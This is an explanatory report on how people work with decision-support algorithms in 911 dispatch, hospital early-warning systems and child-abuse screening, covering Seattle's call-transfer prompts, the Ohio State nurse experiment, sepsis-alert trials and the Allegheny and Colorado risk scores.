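The transfer figures suggest that the software does affect who gets transferred. In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department has since corrected the figure to 32%. If the prompts caused the whole increase, about a quarter of today's transfers (32 of every 132) would not have happened without them. The department can hardly credit the program with that increase and still treat it as incidental to who gets transferred. A dispatcher who makes the final decision may also be blamed for a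 diversion that the software prompted.

More transfers could mean that dispatchers now divert minor cases they used to overlook, or that they divert people who need an ambulance. Sayre had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the line at more similar rates, but said in 2025 that this had not happened. He still considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. He also co-authored the Copenhagen trial, which had found no significant benefit from alerts on the most serious calls.

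### What Seattle has measured

The public learned of the live prompts only in 2026. The department confirmed them in late May, two months after the newspaper began asking, and Beekman published the story on 14 June. Callers had received no notice, and the city had not reviewed the system under its surveillance ordinance. The department had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off.

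The city council's public safety committee discussed the program on 8 September. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that fire chief Harold Scoggins told the committee the program responds to a caller's words, pace and tone, and that the choice to transfer "still rests with the dispatcher". Councilmember Rob Saka approved of that arrangement. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes him as wanting people involved "end to end in the journey". The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, was more concerned with what happens after the transfer, and wants the city to track waits for ambulances that nurses order and consider time limits for them. Scoggins replied that the contractor, which had signed a new five-year contract the year before, would have to agree.

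Kettle's request may matter more for safety than Saka's. A dispatcher can be involved in every call and still never learn which transfers were mistakes. If 1% of 9,000 transfers a year sent a seriously ill person to the wrong place, that would be 90 people, but each dispatcher might have handled only one or two of them, and nobody tells dispatchers about these cases. To find out, the city would have to follow callers after the transfer and record how many needed an ambulance or a hospital bed within a day or so. It would also have to compare transfers made after a prompt with those dispatchers made unprompted.

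Officials told the committee that the University of Washington is evaluating the program. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI now used*, a digest made partly with AI tools, reports that the evaluators have given no results or timetable, and that the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on the city's uses of AI. Sayre has a post at that university, so outsiders will want to see the data and methods as well as the conclusion.

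In November 2026 it emerged that a city technology officer had told the fire department in 2019, before any of this began, that using AI on medical calls carried equity risks (The Daily Chronicle, *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, 2026). She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but the department apparently acted on almost none of them. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), she warned in a memo of bias based on accent, disability and race, and experts now want the city to suspend the prompts until it has completed a public evaluation.

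Accents are a concern because software that transcribes a caller's words wrongly may lose the one phrase that showed the case was serious. Pace and tone vary too, and a caller may describe a heart attack calmly. There is no evidence that Seattle's program treats any group worse, but nobody has published the share of wrongly diverted callers by language, disability and race, which would show whether it does.

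The Seattle Fire Department is more open about a less risky use of Corti's technology. In a pilot that began in August 2026, ambulance crews use a Corti app to transcribe their conversations with patients. The department promises in its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) to tell patients about the app where possible and to switch it off if they object. Crews check the transcript before anything enters the medical record. People who call 911 cannot opt out of the program that may affect whether an ambulance comes.

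### Automated lines for non-emergencies

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has gone further and taken dispatchers off many calls. Since late 2024, a voice program called Ava, made by the Seattle company Aurelian, has answered the county's non-emergency line, which handles matters such as noise complaints and parking problems. People still answer every 911 call. FOX 13's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reports that non-emergency calls had risen by 90% in five years and that the same staff answered both lines. Aurelian's co-founder Max Keenan says that dispatchers are highly trained but are used for minor work.

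Ava, an AI program that answers non-emergency calls in Snohomish County, had handled more than 220,000 calls when KIRO 7 published *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Callers used to wait 10 to 15 minutes, but now Ava picks up at once. They can ask for a person, and Ava transfers anything that looks like an emergency to a dispatcher. Neighbouring Kitsap County has adopted it too. In a demonstration call described in KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026), a woman reports a stolen purse and receives a link to an online form. In another, a caller following a suspected drunk driver is transferred to a dispatcher.

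Most of these calls suit automation well because they are frequent and similar, and a mistake about a parked car is easy to correct. The remaining risk is an emergency that arrives on the wrong line. If one in 200 of the 220,000 callers had an emergency, and the program recognised 95% of those emergencies, it would have missed 55. Neither the county nor Aurelian appears to have published the real figures, and most of the praise for the system comes from them.

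The program used in Craighead County, Arkansas, made such an error. Nicknamed Lezle, it took close to 5,000 calls in its first two months and handled more than half without a dispatcher, according to Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*. Early on, it told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. Dispatchers noticed the fault and told their managers, who can correct such problems or pass them to the programmer.

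Certain words, including "emergency", "breathing" and "fire", can send a Craighead caller straight to a person. This is a sensible safeguard because it doesn't depend on the program classifying the whole call correctly, but it can miss a caller who says "Dad's lips have gone blue", which contains none of those three words. A county can check for such gaps by having staff listen to a random sample of the calls the program closed by itself, since an emergency it missed would not be among the calls it transferred.

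Snohomish County is trying a second Aurelian program, Cora, on live 911 calls. It notes the address, ticks off the questions the dispatcher has covered and displays guidance that staff would otherwise look up in a binder, but it does not speak to the caller. Forgetting to ask for a flat number is a common mistake and easy to see, so the dispatcher can judge a reminder at a glance, but an alert that the patient's heart has stopped is much harder to check.

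### Choosing which calls to look at

Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) began by observing dispatchers, whereas the Copenhagen researchers began with a program and then looked for its effect on dispatchers. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* describes the desk in Wales that sends out critical-care teams, who can bring the skills and equipment of an intensive care unit to a patient by helicopter or car. Two people, one of them a critical-care clinician, staff the desk on 12-hour shifts. They monitor a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a team to about 15 incidents.

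The two of them spend much of their time giving each other unrequested updates, such as news of an incident or a crew. Wilson and colleagues divide the work into three decision steps and conclude that an algorithm would fit best in the first, provided its help is unobtrusive. They cite the Copenhagen trial as a warning that an accurate program may fail to improve people's decisions. Their own study did not test an algorithm, so the recommendation is a well-informed hypothesis.

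Calls arrive at more than one a minute, and fewer than 1% lead to a critical-care team being sent. A program as accurate as the one in Copenhagen, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97.4%, would flag about 13 of the 15 incidents a day that need a team, along with about 52 that don't. Staff could easily read all 65 entries carefully, though they couldn't send a helicopter to each. The rate of false alerts that made Copenhagen's program a poor reason to send a doctor would therefore be acceptable for choosing which calls to read first. The danger is that staff would stop scanning the rest of the list and miss the other two incidents that need a team.

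### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes special controls on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include evaluating and classifying emergency calls and setting priorities for sending police, firefighters and medical aid. Corti's alerts in Copenhagen and its prompts in Seattle would both fit that description, though the Act doesn't apply in Seattle. An assistant like Cora might not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task without materially influencing the decision. Ava is harder to classify because it serves a non-emergency line but also has to identify emergencies.

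An amending law postponed the duties for this class from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then, a supplier must test its system for accuracy, manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. An emergency service that uses such a system must have it overseen by trained staff with the authority to overrule it. The service must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them, and public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before they start using it. Seattle's fire department kept the prompts from callers for more than two years, which these rules would have prohibited had they applied there.

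The Act's rules on human oversight deal mainly with over-reliance. The people overseeing a system must understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and be able to disregard or stop it. These rules address the danger in Seattle. In Copenhagen, dispatchers could already disregard the program and often did, including on 22 calls where it had correctly flagged a cardiac arrest. A dispatch centre could give its staff all the powers to overrule the program that the Act requires and still miss such arrests, unless it also checks which alerts they overrule and what happens to the patients.

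## Nurses with an early-warning algorithm

The dispatchers in Copenhagen often disregarded correct alerts. Nursing students in an American experiment instead followed a hospital algorithm's wrong predictions, even for patients whom nurses judge well without it.

Hospital patients often get worse over several hours, and the first signs can be slight. An early-warning algorithm uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the chance that they will soon need emergency care. Many of these algorithms screen for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is easier to treat early. A nurse with several patients can use these estimates to check first on those at highest risk.

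Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, either alone or with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, annotations marking the most relevant data, or both.

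### How a concern rating becomes a score

The ratings ran up to 10. Because the cases were historical, the researchers knew which patients had needed emergency care. A participant did well by giving those patients high ratings and the others low ones. The researchers then compared the algorithm's effect on the ratings with how well participants told the two groups apart unaided. In simplified form:

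change in performance = 100 × shift in concern in the right direction / unaided gap between the two groups

Suppose nurses without help rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. If a correct prediction raises their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8, they do 1.8/3, or 60%, better. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 4, they do 100% worse, because they are then no more worried about a patient in danger than they would normally be about a stable one.

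Participants did 53% to 67% better with the predictions than unaided when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. The screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Participants followed the bar even when the annotated data did not support it.

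### Why complementary strengths did not combine

The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, so a nurse working with it could in principle correct some of its errors. To do that, the nurse has to know when to discount its prediction, and follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell.

Morey and his colleagues think the prediction changes how a nurse reads the case. A slowly rising heart rate might look like pain or anxiety when the predicted risk is 10%, but like the start of a collapse when it is 80%. By the time she considers whether the prediction is plausible, it has already influenced how she interprets the evidence she would use to check it. The researchers do not think participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the algorithm.

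The ratings also fit a simpler explanation. A nurse who always moves her rating partway towards the prediction would do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, without reading the heart rate any differently. Researchers could test this by having nurses rate each patient before and after seeing the prediction. If the prediction changes how a nurse reads the heart rate, a hospital could hide it until she has recorded her own view. But if she only moves her rating towards it, hiding it would help less, and she would need to learn which kinds of patient the algorithm gets wrong.

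A second experiment also found that bad advice hurt more than good advice helped. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The misled students were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so asking them to flag cases they felt unsure about would not have caught the errors.

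Practising emergency nurses interviewed for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* wanted to get better at checking an AI's output against the patient's symptoms and their own experience. The Ohio State result suggests that this is hard, because participants had the vital signs in front of them and still followed the bar.

### Joint activity testing

The experiment used joint activity testing, a method that the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo describe it in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* as measuring how people and a machine perform together as the task gets harder. The testers collect cases on which the algorithm performs well, moderately or poorly, and have people work through them with and without the algorithm. They then plot joint performance against difficulty. A sudden drop in the line indicates what Ohio State University's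 *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls brittleness, a collapse in performance when conditions become critical.

The main rule is to report the strong, middling and poor cases separately. The following invented figures for 1,000 patients show why:

| Quality of the prediction | Patients | Nurse alone is right | Nurse with the algorithm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 600 (75%) | 720 (90%) |
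| Middling | 150 | 105 (70%) | 108 (72%) |
| Misleading | 50 | 45 (90%) | 20 (40%) |
| **All patients** | **1,000** | **750 (75%)** | **848 (85%)** |

With the algorithm, nurses make 30 mistakes on the patients with misleading predictions, compared with 5 before, though these are the patients they used to judge most accurately. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would miss this and buy the algorithm, because that row shows a gain of ten percentage points.

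The average also depends on which cases the testers choose. If they picked equal numbers of strong, middling and misleading cases, the same nurses would average 78% alone and 67% with the algorithm, and the hospital would reject it. The results for each type of case would stay the same whatever the mix.

To decide whether to switch the algorithm on, the hospital still has to combine the rows somehow. In the example, nurses with the algorithm make 25 more mistakes on the misleading cases and 123 fewer on the rest. The algorithm does more good than harm unless a mistake on a misleading case is, on average, about five times as harmful as one on another case. Rejecting every algorithm that leads to more mistakes on some cases would also lead to avoidable deaths. Separate results let the hospital see the trade-off, and may show it how to reduce the 25 extra mistakes while keeping the reduction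 of 123 on the rest.

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of several approaches to human-machine design, calls the method promising but "not yet definitive". Morey and Rayo want the method to help predict how a team will cope with untested situations, which is its most ambitious aim and the hardest to verify. The tests are also slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data. The researchers accept this and are building software to make the tests easier.

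### Ten patients and 462 participants

Rayo says the number of participants gives his team high confidence in the findings. That number makes the results precise for these ten patients, but they can't represent a whole hospital, and the largest losses probably come from only a few of the ten.

Misleading predictions were probably also more common than on a ward, since the method deliberately includes cases where the algorithm does badly, and even one in a set of ten makes up 10%. On the study's figures, one of the most misleading predictions cancels the benefit of about two of the most correct ones. An algorithm that badly misled nurses on one patient in 50 could therefore still improve their judgement on average. The experiment shows how much harm a misleading prediction can do, but a hospital has to find out how often its own algorithm makes one.

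Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The analysis accounted for differences in experience, and the researchers argue that experience does not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. But the study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to establish whether this holds for nurses with twenty years of experience in intensive care.

A nurse on a ward can also look at the patient's colour, ask him how he feels and come back in half an hour, whereas participants in the experiment had only a screen. Some of their errors would probably have been corrected soon in a real hospital. But a nurse on a night shift with alarms going off has less time to question a low-risk prediction than a student in a quiet room.

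### A trial that reduced deaths

In randomised trials on hospital wards, some alerts have been followed by fewer deaths. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested an algorithm that works from nurses' record-keeping. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes than the rules require. CONCERN detects these patterns and shows each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours as a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly. Everyone on the patient's team can see the icon in their patient list, and it does not interrupt their work.

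The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the icon or continue as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays between 2020 and 2022. The risk of death was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the icon and 265 in 27,869 without it, or about one fewer death for every 250 stays. Patients went home about 15 hours sooner on average. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as staff acting earlier.

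The way the trial counted deaths may exaggerate the benefit. A death counted only if it was the patient's first serious event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. Because units with the icon had more transfers, some of their deaths may not have been counted. This is unlikely to explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, units with the icon would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but they had 133 fewer deaths and only 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 additional transfer patients had died, more than half of the reduction would remain.

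CONCERN starts from the nurse's opinion and passes it on to doctors who may not have noticed her worry, whereas the algorithm in the Ohio State experiment gave nurses a second opinion that could displace their own. In *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's announcement of the trial's publication in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Rossetti says the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

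This dependence may be a weakness. If a green icon reassures a nurse, she may check the patient less often, and having fewer entries in the record could keep the icon green. The lower death rate suggests that any such effect was small overall, but the trial did not report separately on patients whom the algorithm wrongly marked green. Researchers could study the question behind joint activity testing on a real ward by calculating the score afterwards for patients in the usual-care units. They could then find those it would have wrongly marked green and compare them with similar patients whose teams saw the icon.

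### Sepsis alerts and the response to them

A much simpler program also reduced deaths. In the SCREEN trial, 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia switched on a sepsis alert at randomly chosen times between 2019 and 2021. The alert went to a patient's nurse and doctor when the patient met two of three criteria on a standard bedside checklist, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Staff were trained and expected to acknowledge and document each alert. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, among about 60,000 patients, fewer died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on. Patients with an alert were also more likely to get intravenous fluids and a blood test for lactate, which helps show how severe sepsis is.

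Accurate alerts can also fail to improve patient outcomes. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital warning tools, describes a randomised trial of 19,116 patients at one American hospital between 2007 and 2011. The alerts identified patients at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager changed neither outcome. In the SCREEN trial, alerts went to the people treating the patient and included instructions on what to do next. The trials differ in many other ways, but they suggest that the response to an alert can matter more than how sophisticated the algorithm is.

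Most of the other favourable results come from studies without random assignment. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, published in May 2026, followed South Korean hospitals that introduced a warning algorithm in stages. Among patients with sepsis, 9.8% died under standard care and 6.7% died once the algorithm was in use. After adjustment, the risk of death was 22% lower with the algorithm. However, patients with alerts did not get stronger antibiotics or critical care significantly sooner, so if the algorithm saved lives, it isn't clear how. Other improvements in the hospitals over the same period may explain part of the difference.

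Another Korean study has a more serious flaw. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, from January 2026, compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients who received neither in that time. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone responded could end up in the second group because of the arrest, so a quick response would look beneficial even if it had no effect.

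*An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (2026) reports that deaths among patients whom an algorithm classified as having sepsis fell on Lausanne University Hospital wards that used a new sepsis programme, but not on control wards. The algorithm was only one part of that programme. It sorted patients' records every six hours and supplied data for charts of how well each ward was treating sepsis. A standard treatment plan guided the care itself, so the study can't separate the algorithm's effect from the plan's.

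Buyers also can't assume that a widely used product works. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* compares two American systems. At five hospitals using one called TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, though response times were not randomized. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* identifies the other as the Epic Sepsis Model. In an independent check on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and raised about seven false alerts for each true one (a positive predictive value of 12%).

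With such a model, the absence of an alert only slightly lowers the chance that a patient has sepsis. The published figures imply that about 6.6% of all patients in the check had sepsis, compared with about 5.4% of those without an alert. A nurse who was reassured by the lack of an alert would be making the same mistake as the students who trusted a low red bar.

There is still little randomised evidence on whether early-warning algorithms reduce deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, covers four studies of sepsis alerts, all of which found faster or more complete treatment. In a randomised trial in Thailand, 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with 60.1% without it. Only the two non-randomised studies reported an effect on deaths. A larger trial of a Korean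 cardiac-arrest algorithm may help. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to introduce the algorithm in several hospitals in random order. The trial has no results yet, and the research team includes staff of VUNO, a Korean medical software company.

### Two live workflows

Newer systems may phone a patient, ask questions and decide from the answers whether to involve a nurse. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for evaluations of such "agentic" systems published up to 10 September 2026. To qualify, a system had to carry out several steps towards a goal and change course according to what it found. It also had to use an outside tool, act on its surroundings or hand the case over when needed. An icon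 like CONCERN's, which only displays a risk, would not qualify.

A review of 28 reports found 13 that met all the criteria. Only two of those 13 evaluated nurses and AI working together with real patients. The other 11 included laboratory robots and systems tested only on stored or invented cases.

One of the two live systems phoned patients before medical procedures, gave them approved instructions, recorded their answers and passed certain concerns to a nurse. A registered nurse reviewed and signed off all 1,606 calls. The developers estimated that this review took 8.9 minutes per patient, compared with 20 minutes for the usual preparation. But the 20 minutes was the nurses' own estimate, and the developers calculated the 8.9 from the gaps between signed reports, excluding gaps of 40 minutes or more. El Arab and colleagues therefore do not accept the difference as a measured time saving.

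A randomised trial tested a reception chatbot in a hospital's outpatient department and included 2,164 patients in its analysis. Patients spoke mainly to the chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software detected that an answer was uncertain. Satisfaction averaged 3.91 with the chatbot and nurse together and 3.39 with nurses alone, and patients helped by both had to repeat questions less often. Ratings of accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. The trial did not measure patients' later health or the nurses' total workload.

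This arrangement spares the nurse from judging every answer, so she has fewer chances to be misled, but it relies on the software to detect its own mistakes. When reviewers later identified 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers, the software had failed to flag six of them, so a nurse would have had no prompt to check those six. Under the Ohio State team's draft design principles, a machine should go further and show people where its picture of the situation is wrong, including errors that it cannot detect.

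In both workflows, nurses or doctors kept authority over clinical decisions. El Arab and colleagues point out that a nurse's presence at the end of a process does not prove that she had the time or information to catch an error. They found no study of who is accountable for an AI-related error or what a harmed patient can do about it.

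## Screening reports of child abuse

Child abuse hotlines in the United States receive about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The workers who screen these calls consult risk scores, but they also hear the caller's account, which the scores leave out. The nursing students who followed a hospital algorithm's wrong predictions had only data on a screen to judge their patients by.

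A worker who screens a report of abuse often has only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the family. If she wrongly decides not to, a child may go on being hurt, or die. An unnecessary investigation does harm too, because an official questions parents and children at home and may recommend taking the children away. Agencies don't have the staff to visit every family and investigate about half of all reports nationally, so a risk score mostly changes which families get a visit, not how many.

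### How the Allegheny score works

The best-known score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

When a report comes in, a call screener enters the people in the household, and the program searches the county's records on them. These include earlier reports of abuse, welfare benefits, criminal cases and use of public mental health services. Researchers built the first model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 pieces of information available on each. For every child, the current model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The program converts that chance into a rank from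 1 to 20, and the household gets the highest rank of any of its children. Large families are more likely to score high because an additional child can raise the household's rank but can't lower it.

A rank is easy to misread as a probability. In a similar Colorado tool, the chance that a child would be removed from home was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15, three-quarters of the way up the scale, and 48% at a score of 20. The screen also displayed these probabilities, but Grimon and Mills found that workers seemed to discuss only the score.

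By 2024, Allegheny's screeners saw a label instead of a number for some families. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default, and often do. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed an earlier version of the high-risk default 61% of the time. Investigators never see the score. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, including sexual abuse, whatever the score.

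### What the caller adds

A family's history and a caller's account are separate pieces of evidence, and a worker who combines them well can do better than either the score or a worker without it. The standard rule for combining evidence uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = odds from the records × (how common such a call is for children in danger / how common it is for other children)

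Suppose the records give one child a 2% chance of being in serious danger and another child 14%. A teacher reports that the first child has burns on both hands, and such a call is 20 times as common for children in danger as for others. The odds rise from 2/98 to 40/98, a chance of about 29%. A neighbour complains that the second child plays outside late, and such a call is only a fifth as common for children in danger as for others. The chance falls from 14% to about 3%. A program that ranked the children by their records alone would send the investigator to the second child first, even though the first is more likely to be in danger. But if both callers had given the same vague account, only the records could have shown which child was more likely to be in danger.

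The multiplication works only if the call adds new information. If the neighbour is repeating a complaint she made last year, that complaint is already in the records and the worker would count it twice. The worker therefore has to know what went into the score. According to Grimon and Mills, the Colorado workers did know, and their supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised only the family's history. Other researchers interviewed screeners in Allegheny and found that they didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some screeners re-ran the tool with slightly different entries to find out.

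This advantage could shrink. The Colorado program left out the current allegation because the text of new reports never reached the state servers that calculated the scores. Software like Seattle's already analyses emergency calls as they happen, and a program that did the same for child-abuse calls would have much of the information that only the worker has now. Grimon and Mills suggest keeping some information for the workers alone, partly because it reminds them that their own judgement matters. That makes sense if the aim is a good team, but it could also leave the agency with a weaker algorithm than it could have.

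### When the displayed scores were wrong

For a time after the Allegheny tool's launch, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from an incomplete history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports on which workers were free to decide, from 2015 to 2017, before and after the launch.

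Most errors in the displayed scores were small, but workers did well on the families whose scores were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those they visited in the second. Families who should have had the highest-risk flag were about as likely to get a visit when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right.

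Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families that the program had wrongly flagged for a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could waive. That is lower than the 66% for all flagged families but higher than the 45% for reports in general. Some of the wrongly flagged families probably had fairly high correct scores, so it isn't clear how many of these investigations the error caused.

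Workers could have produced these results without noticing any errors. Someone who gave the score little weight and relied on the call and the records would also have investigated more of the underestimated families. Workers didn't ignore the tool altogether, since their investigation rate for the highest-risk cases rose from 58% to 71% after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the missing history in the original records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. People hired since the launch lack that experience and may be easier to mislead.

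### The Colorado experiment

Grimon and Mills tested whether showing workers a score protects children. In Larimer County, Colorado, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to review new reports. They hear the full account of the call before anyone looks up the score, so unlike the nursing students, they can form a view first.

From November 2020 to March 2022, the tool displayed scores for a randomly chosen set of households and none for the others. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The sample contained 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see it. To measure harm, the researchers counted six kinds of hospital visits linked to abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report.

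| | Score hidden | Change with score shown | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | .068 |
| Index combining all six kinds of visit | 0 (average) | −0.05 standard deviations | .046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | .004 |

The fall in injuries is the easiest result to understand, but it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The index is just significant, but the researchers had registered only its six components in advance, not the way of combining them or the third measure. Other ways of combining the visits gave similar results, the weakest with a P value of .100. The researchers also dropped 544 children whom an earlier draft had included, because the overflow meetings about them had not used the tool. Showing the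 score probably reduced harm, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Teams with the score seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, though they did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what was new in the report. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes.

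*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. They rarely changed a decision to match a score, saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. Yet outcomes improved in Larimer County even though the decisions of teams who saw the score matched it no more closely than those of teams who couldn't see it. This complicates the idea of under-reliance, because how often workers follow a score may not show whether it is useful to them.

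### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

Some of the agency's legal duties to investigate don't depend on risk, so the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills simulated one instead. Their imaginary rule investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share that workers investigated. They applied it to the children whose teams had seen no score:

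| Workers' decision | Algorithm's decision | Outcome used in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What happened to the child |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | What happened to the child |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | The same, assuming the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | What happened, minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

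The third row favours the algorithm because it counts every investigation the algorithm would have skipped as useless. Even so, children did better with the human-algorithm team unless the assumed benefit of a visit was implausibly large, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore evidence of augmentation, but the claim of synergy depends on a simulation.

A second analysis tested whether the county should require an investigation for the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and got no visit, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score, but only 0.1 above when they had one. Teams that saw the score were already finding most of the children such a rule would catch.

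### Two measures of racial disparity

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared Allegheny workers' decisions with those the score would have made alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the work. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, give these shares of reported children selected for investigation:

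| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The comparison is somewhat skewed against the score, because the rule used for it would select 58% of all children for investigation, while workers investigated about 47% of Black and white children together. A much stricter rule, selecting only children flagged for mandatory investigation, would select 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points that is still wider than the workers' gap.

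Other researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about the same tool. According to the county's 2024 review, a draft of *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8 after the launch. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

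Both results can be right, because one gap is between all Black and all white children and the other is between Black and white children with similar scores. If workers investigated every high-scoring child and nobody else, they would treat children with the same score alike. But a larger share of Black children have high scores, so the overall gap would be 17.9 points. Whether that gap is unjust depends on whether the higher scores reflect greater danger or more official attention in the past.

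The Colorado trial provides little evidence about race because it included only 170 Black children. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. This difference largely disappeared when teams had the score, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. In the simulation, using the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did.

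### Predicting the agency's own decisions

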